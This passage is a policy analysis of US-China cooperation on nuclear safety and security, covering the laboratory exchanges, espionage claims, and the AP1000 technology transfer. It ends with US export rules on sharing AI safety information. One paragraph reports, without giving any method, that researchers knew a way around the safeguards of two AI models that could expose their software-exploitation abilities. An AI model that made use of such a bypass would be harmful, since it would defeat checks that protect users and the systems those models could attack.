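| Sustainable environment strategy | Energy and environment |
| Shock waves and materials | Not included |
| Lasers and fusion | Not included |
| Computational physics | Not included |
| Accelerators | Not included |
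| Neutron scattering | Not included |
| Commercial use of technology | Not included |
| Not on their list | Technologies for verifying agreements and for cooperative monitoring |

Hecker had recommended that the cooperation start with scientific research, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and that it include the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department at first allowed work only on nonproliferation and safeguards. The Energy Department told its scientists to coordinate with an oversight group on every contact. The group had members from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

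Officials were worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. They had another reason for caution because, as Hecker recounts, the academy hosting his October visit tested a nuclear device in western China while he was there. According to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard that Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. Weapons laboratories study shock waves, computation and fusion when they expect to lose the ability to test. Chinese scientists told Hecker that they were preparing for an end to testing, much as the Americans were.

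Hecker objected that the restrictions cut the laboratories' ties to the Chinese weapons scientists, whom they had most wanted to reach. The Energy Department brought in its other laboratories with safeguards expertise, and China brought in its civilian institutes. The narrow list also offered the weapons academy little that it wanted. In 2004 Hu Side, a former director of the academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks, the subject to which the program was limited.

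The excluded subjects carried a real military risk, and a list was a simple way to avoid it, but the officials gave up much of their access to the people who looked after China's warheads. In August 2004, after the program had ended, Los Alamos proposed a middle course. The program would restart slowly, and the laboratories would set out the benefits, the risks and ways to reduce the risks for each area of work, including fundamental science.

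### The June 1998 demonstration

A Chinese steering group began meeting American counterparts in 1995. Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In its first two years the program held five large workshops and many smaller meetings.

The projects' main product was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. American and Chinese scientists showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine separate technologies into one system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Each safeguard has gaps that others can cover. A guard at the gate may not notice an employee who takes out a few grams at a time, but the accounts should eventually show a shortage. An alarm would immediately reveal a theft that might take weeks to show up in the accounts.

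Zhang explains in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* that the program aimed to interest China in better security by showing what a modern system could do. A demonstration could do this without the Americans entering a weapons site or learning where China kept its material, and the Chinese could decide afterwards what to adopt. This also meant that the Americans could not check how much China adopted at military sites. The program stopped the next year, after a congressional committee alleged in the Cox Report that there had been Chinese espionage at the US weapons laboratories.

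### The 1998 agreement and its working groups

Civilian cooperation continued under a different document, the *Agreement on Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technologies* (1998) between the U.S. Department of Energy and China's State Development Planning Commission. It authorized them to exchange technical information on subjects such as export controls, accounting for and guarding nuclear material, and technology for international safeguards.

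A joint committee ran the work and met about once a year. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *US, China Hold Joint Meeting to Discuss Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technology* lists the committee's five working groups, which covered nuclear energy technology, safeguards and security, environment and waste, emergency management, and radioactive sources. The NRC and the State and Commerce Departments took part on the US side, so the agencies that license exports could hear what the laboratories were planning.

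In January 2004 the Energy Department and the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees nuclear material, added a statement of intent. USINFO (2004), a US government information service, reported that the two agencies would set up training and exchanges on much the same security subjects and work with the IAEA.

For a second joint demonstration in 2005, the United States and China evaluated the protection of two facilities at the China Institute of Atomic Energy and installed a test field for outdoor sensors. They held workshops on insider threats and on deciding what kind of attack a site should be able to withstand. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved security around radioactive sources near the venues, since a terrorist could spread such material with ordinary explosives. Hecker counts upgrades at 11 facilities on eight sites, which held 7 million curies of radioactive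 material, while Pregenzer counts seven sites. Chinese customs officials also worked with the Americans on detecting nuclear material in shipping containers and recognizing goods that could help make weapons.

The agreement also covered work beyond safety and security. Pregenzer lists research on the nuclear fuel cycle among the work under it, and one working group dealt with energy technology. Pan describes later joint research on molten-salt reactors with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a 2014 arrangement that let the Energy Department test materials in a Chinese experimental fast reactor. The same government channel could therefore serve both safety work and the development of new reactors.

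Officials separated civilian and military sites more strictly. Zhang regretted this, because the Chinese military holds the largest stocks of weapons-usable material and all the warheads. He expected some lessons to reach defense facilities, since their staff attended the training and the China Atomic Energy Authority was responsible for both civilian and military material. Hecker is unsure in one passage how much the defense complex adopted, but in another he believes that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. His uncertainty fits the evidence better, because the Americans had lost direct contact with the defense complex.

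### The Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

The largest joint project was a training complex on the edge of Beijing. China committed to building one at the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, and the two governments signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding for Cooperation in Establishing a Center of Excellence* in January 2011. The memorandum calls the two sides "Participants", while the 1998 agreement calls them "Parties". Governments usually use "Participants" in documents they do not intend to be legally binding.

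Construction began in October 2013, at least a year later than the Americans had expected. US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz helped open the center on March 18, 2016.

*An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016) describes the site, which has a firing range, a mock nuclear processing facility, a simulated bunker, a dormitory and a laboratory that can analyze tiny traces of nuclear material. A Chinese state body built the site, hired the staff and runs it. NNSA supplied measuring equipment and certified reference materials, samples of known composition used to check that instruments read correctly. It also helped write courses and, at first, teach them. The test facilities largely follow those at Sandia.

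Pregenzer called the project "a substantial investment by both countries" but gave no sum. China probably paid most of the cost, since it was responsible for the buildings and for running the site.

By the time the center opened, the long collaboration behind it had supported more than 50 training and technical exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016). The Chinese courses were based on these exchanges. That count doesn't show whether Chinese guards are now more likely to stop a thief. China has kept the center running for ten years as relations with Washington worsened, which is somewhat better evidence of the center's value to China.

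It has also remained a meeting place. In July 2026, while official channels were down, American and Chinese experts met there for an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security, including the use of AI. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that helps organize the talks, reports that the experts agreed on keeping humans in the loop wherever nuclear facilities use AI.

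### Converting research reactors

Some research reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, which a thief could use in a bomb without enriching it further. Converting a reactor means redesigning its core to run on uranium enriched to less than 20%, which is impractical for weapons.

China had designed a small reactor of this kind, the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, and sold it to several countries. Each reactor held about a kilogram of weapons-grade fuel. American specialists helped with the calculations for a new core, and Chinese industry made the new fuel. The China Institute of Atomic Energy converted its own reactor in 2016. China, the United States and the IAEA then worked with Ghana to convert its reactor in 2017 and with Nigeria in 2018, and the old fuel went back to China.

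Each reactor held only a small amount of this fuel, less than the 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. But two countries no longer have any of it to guard, and anyone can count that result, which is rarely possible with training. The division of work also limited what either side had to reveal, because China already knew its own reactor and the Americans already knew how to convert one.

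### Peer review between operators

Plant operators have a separate channel for safety, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Chinese operators are members. Engineers from other member companies visit a plant, watch the staff at work, interview them and compare what they find with the association's standards.

The association gives its report to the operator and does not publish it. Managers are more likely to admit a problem if they do not expect it to reach the press or lose them business. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a plant has fixed the faults that reviewers found, so they have to rely on the national regulator for that. This is one reason operator reviews and the NRC's work with the Chinese regulator complement each other.

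An American reviewer who advises a Chinese plant is giving assistance under Part 810, so the reviewer's employer may need authorization, just as a consultancy would. Keeping the plant's information confidential does not change this, and the association cannot grant the authorization itself.

### The request for coded locks

The best-known refusal concerned permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979, went to China as a private citizen and became the first Westerner to visit its nuclear test site. His hosts asked for American help with the locks, and he took the request to Washington.

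Energy Department officials refused. Agnew recalled them saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, which he thought very short-sighted. Hecker's account relies on Agnew's memory, so the officials may have had reasons that he did not hear or repeat.

The reason they gave is weak. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. But China counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and a warhead lock is not a weapon. US secrecy law was a stronger reason. The design of a warhead lock is classified, and Part 810 covers only unclassified technology, so no export licence could have allowed the US to share it.

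There were also practical arguments for refusing. Explaining a lock can reveal how the warhead behind it works, and a government that trusts its locks may feel able to keep more weapons ready to fire. Agnew's position was supported by the risk that an unauthorized Chinese launch could have killed a great many people, and by the fact that the United States had already shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union. This request came through a contact between experts, although RAND says China received no similar help because such contacts were missing.

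Refusing may not have kept the technology from China for long. In their 1994 paper for Curtis, Hecker and his colleagues gave their opinion that China might already have had help with the locks from Russia. They also concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on design features to keep its weapons safe. Some of their Chinese contacts had expressed interest in working on weapons safety, but the State Department left the subject out of the laboratory program.

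The United States did work with Russia on warhead safety and security, under an agreement that ran from 1994 to 2005. Hecker points out that the Americans and Russians cooperated as equals, having conducted 1,054 and 715 nuclear tests, whereas China had conducted about 45 and would have had more to learn. American help could therefore have improved safety more in China than in Russia, but it also risked giving away more. This may partly explain why the United States treated the two countries differently.

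## Did the safety cooperation leak technology, and why did it end?

China has acquired a great deal of American reactor technology, mostly by paying for it. A US government panel also found that Chinese spies had obtained secret information about American warheads. The main accounts of the joint safety and security projects mention no such loss resulting from that work. Suspicion of Chinese espionage nevertheless ended contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories in 1999, and by 2026 official cooperation on nuclear security had broken down too.

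### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to find out whether two American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the US nuclear weapons laboratories, because in 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. China had information on seven US warheads in all.

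The committee concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles. According to Hecker, nuclear spying took up only a small section of the committee's very long report, but it dominated the news.

On March 6, 1999, the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Nine months later prosecutors indicted him for moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer. They did not charge him with espionage, yet they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized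 when releasing him. The Times later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious and thinks the final charge understated them. But in almost thirty years, nobody has proved the accusation of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox Report for making alarming claims with too little evidence. They found that some important facts were wrong and several conclusions were unwarranted. Readers could not tell from the report how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources.

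A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence and reached a more careful conclusion. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern US warheads. The information had probably sped up parts of China's program by showing its designers where to concentrate. The panel thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons.

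The joint projects had not begun when the information surfaced in 1995, so they cannot have been its source, but the dates do not rule out earlier visits. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with other weapons scientists in 1988, and another group came in February 1994. Nobody has publicly tied these visits to a leak, but the Jeremiah panel asked for a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, while noting that the contacts could be valuable for weapons safety and nonproliferation. Hecker writes that the government ignored this advice.

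The best-documented transfer of weapons information through these contacts was from China to the United States. When Harold Agnew visited China's test site, he picked up rock samples and gave them to Los Alamos to analyze. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. Pan reports that what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

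### How much of China's progress was its own?

Hecker argues that China's weapons program was mainly a Chinese achievement, although he accepts that espionage helped. In 1994 he found primitive facilities at the academy that designs China's warheads. The academy has since built large X-ray machines, a fusion laser and supercomputers much like those at the American laboratories. It also opened a graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Most of this happened after the cooperation broke off in 1999, so continuing American help cannot explain it.

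The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because knowledge that China gained before 1999 could have taken years to produce results. Hecker also has a stake in the answer, since he started the laboratory program.

Hecker concedes that Chinese visitors, in his view, wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted any particular secret. Scientists who returned from American universities and institutions knew how to check computer programs against experiments and run experiments with more discipline. He thinks specific information soon goes out of date, "whereas learning the 'how' could last forever".

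If he is right, a strict ban on controlled documents would have protected the less valuable half of what China gained. But most of this learning happened through open research and ordinary university degrees, so ending the work on locks and plutonium accounting could do little to stop it.

### Loral, Hughes and the Chinese rockets

The satellite case that prompted the Cox inquiry is a clearer warning because it began with an attempt to prevent accidents. American companies were launching civilian satellites on Chinese rockets. After launches failed, Loral Space & Communications and Hughes Electronics helped Chinese engineers work out why. The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to help, since they wanted to avoid losing more satellites.

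A rocket that launches satellites has much in common with a ballistic missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that both use a guidance part with a fault that makes one launch in five fail. American engineers help to find the fault, and the failure rate drops to one in 20. Satellite owners lose fewer satellites, but 19 out of 20 missiles would now work instead of 16. The engineers would have improved the missile without designing a weapon or handing over a blueprint.

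The government charged both companies with violating the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exports of military technology. Loral settled in January 2002 for $14 million, and Hughes paid $32 million.

The penalties do not show whether the help improved Chinese missiles, or by how much, because an exporter breaks these rules by sending controlled help without permission. Hecker reports a separate claim that China gained a "significant benefit" in the reliability of its launch vehicles and, by extension, in missile guidance. The harm could have been large or slight, depending on how many parts the missiles shared with the rocket and on whether Chinese engineers would soon have found the fault themselves.

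Help with reactor safety usually carries less of this risk. For example, a better flood barrier at a power station does not help anyone build a warhead. The risk is higher when civilian and military reactors use the same kind of part, as critics feared with the AP1000's pumps.

### What China bought with the AP1000

By far the largest transfer of American reactor knowledge was legal. Westinghouse is widely believed to have won the Chinese order partly because it offered to share more technology than its French and Russian rivals, according to *China's Nuclear Forces* (Hibbs, 2021), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China.

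In the 2007 deal, Westinghouse supplied engineering and major components under one contract, and a separate licence let Chinese firms use the AP1000 technology in China. A law firm quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the package included information on design, operation and maintenance. Westinghouse kept its intellectual property, and Chinese firms could export modified AP1000s only in partnership with it.

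The licence made one large exception to its restrictions, which let China develop a bigger reactor on the same principles and sell it to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to US export law. Westinghouse had the right to take part in those sales or be compensated for its technology. The resulting reactor was the CAP1400. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service judged that the transfer appeared "crucial" to China's plans to export reactors, because few people thought China had a competitive design of its own.

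That judgment soon looked less certain when China introduced the Hualong One, which Hibbs describes as a further development of French and American technology. The reactor's supporters in Chinese industry and government challenged Westinghouse's place in the market. Even so, Pan notes that China now operates more AP1000s than any other country.

Westinghouse knew its share of the work would shrink, as it had after a similar deal with South Korea in the 1980s. US firms at first supplied parts worth several hundred million dollars for each Korean reactor, but by 2006 that had fallen to about $100 million. A company may reasonably accept such a decline in return for a large sale. The US government had a different interest, but the 2015 hearing suggests it left much of the judgment to business. When a senator asked whether US restrictions would cover a Chinese reactor copied from an American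 one, NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, replied that companies decide which technology to transfer and officials then review the request (Senate Foreign Relations Committee).

Pan writes that China acquired its American reactor technology "not through theft but through formal collaboration". This is a fair description of the sale, but US prosecutors also allege theft. In May 2014 they charged Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. One officer allegedly stole specifications for the AP1000's pipes, pipe supports and pipe routes through the buildings, along with internal Westinghouse emails about its negotiations with the Chinese buyer. China was already a licensed customer at the time of the alleged theft, so a licence evidently does not remove the motive to steal, especially when stolen emails could help the buyer bargain over the next contract.

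### Sealed pumps and the 2018 restrictions

In the AP1000's sealed pumps, the motor and the pump share one casing, so no rotating shaft passes through the wall where radioactive coolant could leak. This improves safety in power stations and for submarine crews. At the 2015 hearing, Senator Robert Menendez said that Curtiss-Wright made the coolant pumps for US naval submarines and a scaled-up version for the AP1000. He asked whether China could copy the pumps for its submarines, and whether its military was trying to.

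Thomas Countryman of the State Department said he had information on this but could share it only in a classified session. In public he said there was "no doubt" that China would try to benefit from technology transfer, including for military purposes, and that officials would use licensing to frustrate the attempt. He also confirmed that diverting the technology to naval reactors would violate the 123 agreement.

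The administration sent Congress its assessment of the agreement with classified annexes. In the unclassified part, it warned that China was using foreign technology and closer ties between civilian and military industry to modernize its forces, and called for close scrutiny of every Chinese user. The Congressional Research Service quotes this general warning but describes the pump problem only as a concern that people had raised. The public record therefore gives reason to worry about the pumps, but it does not show that China diverted any or could have copied them.

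Some evidence points the other way. Copying a pump requires suitable materials and skilled production as well as a sample. Curtiss-Wright's 2025 application to supply Sanmen suggests that Chinese firms had not fully replaced the American pump even in power stations, though the buyer may have had other reasons to prefer the original.

Hibbs links the 2018 policy's strict line on small reactors partly to the 2015 discussion of the pumps and partly to the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the older of China's two main nuclear companies. CNNC develops pressurized water reactors for power stations and naval vessels. It also processes nuclear fuel for civilian and military use, and in 2020 the Pentagon put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military.

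That overlap gave officials good reason to doubt promises about civilian use, because an engineer could move from one program to the other without changing employer. Hibbs points out that scientists cross between civilian and military work in every nuclear-weapon state, so the overlap shows a possible route for a leak but is not evidence that a leak occurred.

### Did the safety and security projects leak?

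The table separates the routes by which American knowledge reached China.

| Route | What China obtained | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000 sale | Design, operating and maintenance information | Licensed contracts |
| Hacking of Westinghouse | Pipe specifications and internal emails | US charges of 2014 |
| Experts recruited for CGN | Help with reactor design and components | Allen Ho's guilty plea |
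| Satellite launches | Advice after launch failures | Settlements with Loral and Hughes |
| Espionage on warheads | At least basic design information | Jeremiah panel |
| Official energy research | Joint work on new types of reactor | Government programs |
| Safety and security projects | Training, equipment and security methods | No loss of secrets in the main accounts |

The lack of a known leak from the safety and security projects is evidence, though not proof, that none occurred. Hecker and Pan both favor cooperation, and a successful leak might never become public. But the investigations after 1999 were intense, and a case involving the projects would have helped the many members of Congress who wanted to end them.

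The closest thing to such a case came up at the 2015 hearing. Senator Edward Markey said that dozens of Chinese nationals had received unescorted access to five American nuclear plants for two months, in the same period as the alleged hacking of Westinghouse. He asked whether any of them had helped the hackers. Countryman could not say, and he pointed out that American experts had similar access to Chinese plants. The overlapping dates and the open investigation are a reason to check visitors carefully, but they do not prove a leak.

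Safety work and reactor development were less separate than the table implies, since both went through the same government channel. In his 2015 written statement, Klotz also listed joint research on "separations technologies", the chemistry used to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Any benefit China later gets from this research will result from US officials' decision to share it.

The China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main partner in the security projects, belongs to CNNC and is central to China's fast reactor program. Around 1960 it researched a uranium compound that China needed for its first bombs, though its president told Hecker in 1994 that it had done no weapons research since 1970. American officials could not be sure that help sent to this institute would stay with civilian staff.

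Whether a leak does harm depends on what knowledge leaks as well as who receives it. The United States would be worse off if China's military copied a pump for its submarines, but both countries would be safer if it copied a better method of detecting missing plutonium.

### How the cooperation broke down

After the Cox Report, US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese nuclear scientists, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The civilian regulators kept working together, and NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield visited China in the spring of 2001.

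Relations improved after the September 11 attacks, and in late 2003 NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, wrote to the Chinese side to propose resuming laboratory contacts. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese warhead research, wanted the letter to state that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not to say that it had been beneficial, because the Cox Report had convinced too many people that only China had gained. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006 and then gave up.

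Hu Side, the academy's former director, gave Hecker a reason for the condition. Chinese media had repeated the Cox Report's claims, and much of the public believed them. The scientists who had built China's bombs found that even friends and relatives now thought they had succeeded by stealing, and the government held a gala to honor them in response. The report had therefore made Chinese weapons scientists less willing to work with Americans on security.

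Civilian cooperation resumed in 2004 and grew for about a decade, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed out of it. Before he became president, Barack Obama said he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not meet Qian's conditions either.

The Chinese academy also worked with Russian weapons institutes throughout. That cooperation began in the early 1990s and was continuing in 2020, when the academy's president wrote to his Russian counterparts about it. Hecker's review of Russian sources found mostly work on science relevant to nuclear weapons, and little mention of security, export controls or accounting for nuclear material. The break with the United States left China's weapons scientists with a foreign partner that apparently had less interest in the subjects most important to American safety.

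The civilian cooperation declined more slowly, without a scandal as sudden as the one in 1999. From 2013 China restricted its experts' travel abroad. American prosecutors indicted CGN a month after the Beijing security center opened in 2016. The 2018 policy ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor with CNNC. The pandemic then interrupted most of the remaining meetings.

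In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical nuclear cooperation as "essentially nonexistent". He saw little political support in Washington for reviving it. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accused the Energy Department of letting China exploit research paid for by American taxpayers. Hecker found the report alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

### What remains

Unofficial meetings have maintained some contact. From 2014, Stanford University brought American laboratory experts together with Chinese weapons analysts and civilian scientists to study how terrorists might attack and how to trace nuclear material to its source. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) summarizes this work. Because a university hosted the meetings, participants could discuss subjects that the two governments had stopped discussing.

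The dialogue at the Beijing center on July 28 and 29, 2026 was of this kind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative organized it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Chinese state center that runs the site (NTI 2026). The experts discussed using AI to detect intruders and manage data, security rules for small and advanced reactors, and how to discourage governments from attacking civilian nuclear plants. They also discussed a 2027 review of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The group has met several times since 2018 and continued through the years in which official contact collapsed.

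Another unofficial group met in Vienna in December 2025 to discuss how the two countries might collaborate on AI and nuclear energy, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

In 2020, Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, studied several semi-official nuclear dialogues with China. According to Hecker, Roberts found that they helped each side understand the other's terms and fears but did not lead to lasting policy changes. Experts at such meetings can recommend a new sensor for a Chinese plant, but they cannot license its export or order anyone to install it.

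### Did Chinese practice improve because of American help?

Chinese nuclear safety and security clearly improved during the years of cooperation. It is much harder to show how much the United States contributed, because China had other foreign help and its own reasons to avoid accidents and theft.

The preparations for the 2008 Beijing Olympics are the best evidence of a direct effect. When Hecker raised the risk of nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it was not a problem in China. He says it took several visits and workshops on American experience to change their minds. The joint security work near the venues followed, along with the removal of thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. Hecker is describing his own success, and the Games would have prompted tighter security anyway. Still, the Chinese experts changed their position after hearing the American arguments,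 and outsiders could measure the work that followed.

The United States also had a good influence on China's nuclear exports, though more through bargaining than through joint projects. It made better export controls a condition of reactor sales. China canceled a uranium conversion plant for Iran in 1997, published lists of controlled goods and later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. US intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 recorded no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran. From 2007 the Energy Department trained more than 100 Chinese export control officials a year. Private Chinese dealers continued to sell sensitive goods, and Countryman told the Senate that Beijing had not yet committed enough money or political will to stop them.

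The evidence on reactor safety is mostly about institutions. American training of the Chinese regulator probably made accidents less likely, but Hecker and Pan give no inspection results or accident rates from before and after it. Countryman told senators that working on the AP1000 strengthened China's safety culture, but he was there to win support for the new agreement. The AP1000's safer design is a more concrete reason to expect a benefit. That benefit came through commercial sales and was smaller than expected in 2015, when China planned 32 more AP1000s after the first four.

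China may have made its warheads safer without official American help, which Washington refused to give. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues believed that Chinese warheads lacked two standard protections: a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the ordinary explosive around the core goes off by accident at a single point, and an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. In July 1996 China claimed to have successfully tested a device that used the safer explosive.

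Chinese scientists had told Hecker two years earlier that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. According to Hui Zhang's research, the same series of tests also gave China smaller, lighter warheads and the knowledge it needed to put several on one missile.

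## Does sending AI safety information to China need a US licence today?

As of December 2026, a US company can share most of what it knows about preventing harm from AI systems with a recipient in China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a US trade blacklist. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover AI, let companies share technology unless a particular rule requires a licence. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act forbids nuclear help abroad until the government authorizes it.

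### What the EAR restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to anything of US origin, anything sent from the United States, and some foreign products made with US parts or technology, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. An unpublished memo written in California on how to test a chatbot therefore falls under the EAR, but it does not necessarily need a licence. Items that are not on BIS's list of controlled items need one only for certain destinations, recipients and uses.

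The strictest controls on AI concern advanced chips. Companies need a licence to send these chips to any firm headquartered in China, and the controls extend to associated software and technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A few safety ideas could fall under them. For example, an American designer might want to show a Chinese partner how to build a chip that will run a model only with an authorized key. The explanation would be meant for safety, but it could also teach the partner how to make the controlled chip.

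The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licences to export some chips to China with case-by-case review. The Export Administration Regulations use "commodities" to mean physical goods, so the change did not make it easier to share chip designs.

Other rules depend on who receives the item or what they will do with it. A company needs a licence to send certain items to Chinese military users. BIS can also require a licence for any item under the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk that Chinese military intelligence will get the item. It can impose this requirement on a single company by writing to it.

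The most important of these rules for safety information is the Entity List, the blacklist that already includes CGN. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the list's licence requirements apply in addition to the rest of the EAR. For most listed firms, they cover every item under the EAR, however harmless. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds firms by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously. A single department can therefore keep a Chinese AI developer on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

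It can be hard to tell which firms the list covers. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change for a year. The suspension was set to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS took further action (BIS, 2025). Before sending anything to a listed firm's subsidiary, a US company has to check whether BIS has done that.

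Sharing technology with a foreign national in the US (a "deemed export") needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that person's home country would need one. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco can therefore usually work on unpublished AI safety code without a licence.

Published information is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whoever receives it. An American can also usually explain a published method to an ordinary Chinese firm without a licence, because even the unpublished parts of the explanation rarely involve controlled technology. Part 810, the rule for nuclear technology, is stricter about both foreign staff and explanations of published work.

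### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence requirement for one kind of AI information, the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. The rule also restricted chip exports worldwide.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria, but expected some to soon. Published weights were exempt, as were closed weights trained with less computing than the most powerful published model.

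Developers could also build on a published model. If the original training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer added 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the new model stayed outside the control because the addition was less than 10%.

The control also applied outside the United States. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained a model on US-controlled chips would have needed a US licence to give it to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The same presumption would have applied whether the recipient was a Chinese safety laboratory or a commercial rival, because the control depended on how much computing was used to train the model and whether the model had been published.

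On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that called for new worldwide permits, but these were for chips. Days earlier, it had said it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" (Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*).

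The control on model weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule contains no replacement and instead tightens control over computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center gives Chinese companies remote use of a large amount of computing power.

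The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the BIS measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A typical safety test would need far fewer. But the threshold applies to the total capacity the data center supplies to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so even a small joint experiment could put a center over it if the center already supplies them with nearly that much.

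### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS can also control a particular model without a general rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the US developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

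A US company reportedly prompted the letter by telling officials that researchers knew a way around the models' safeguards. This could give users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. The account comes from Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

The firm considered the legal basis new in two ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.

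The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would give BIS clear authority over remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the extra authority. That weakens the claim that BIS already had the authority in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, partly on this ground.

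The department withdrew the letter less than three weeks after sending it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that neither model still needed a licence, even for deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards.

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. A company planning a long safety project with a Chinese partner therefore cannot rely on published rules alone. Part 810 is much stricter, but an applicant can read it and the 2018 policy before signing a contract.

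### Four kinds of safety information

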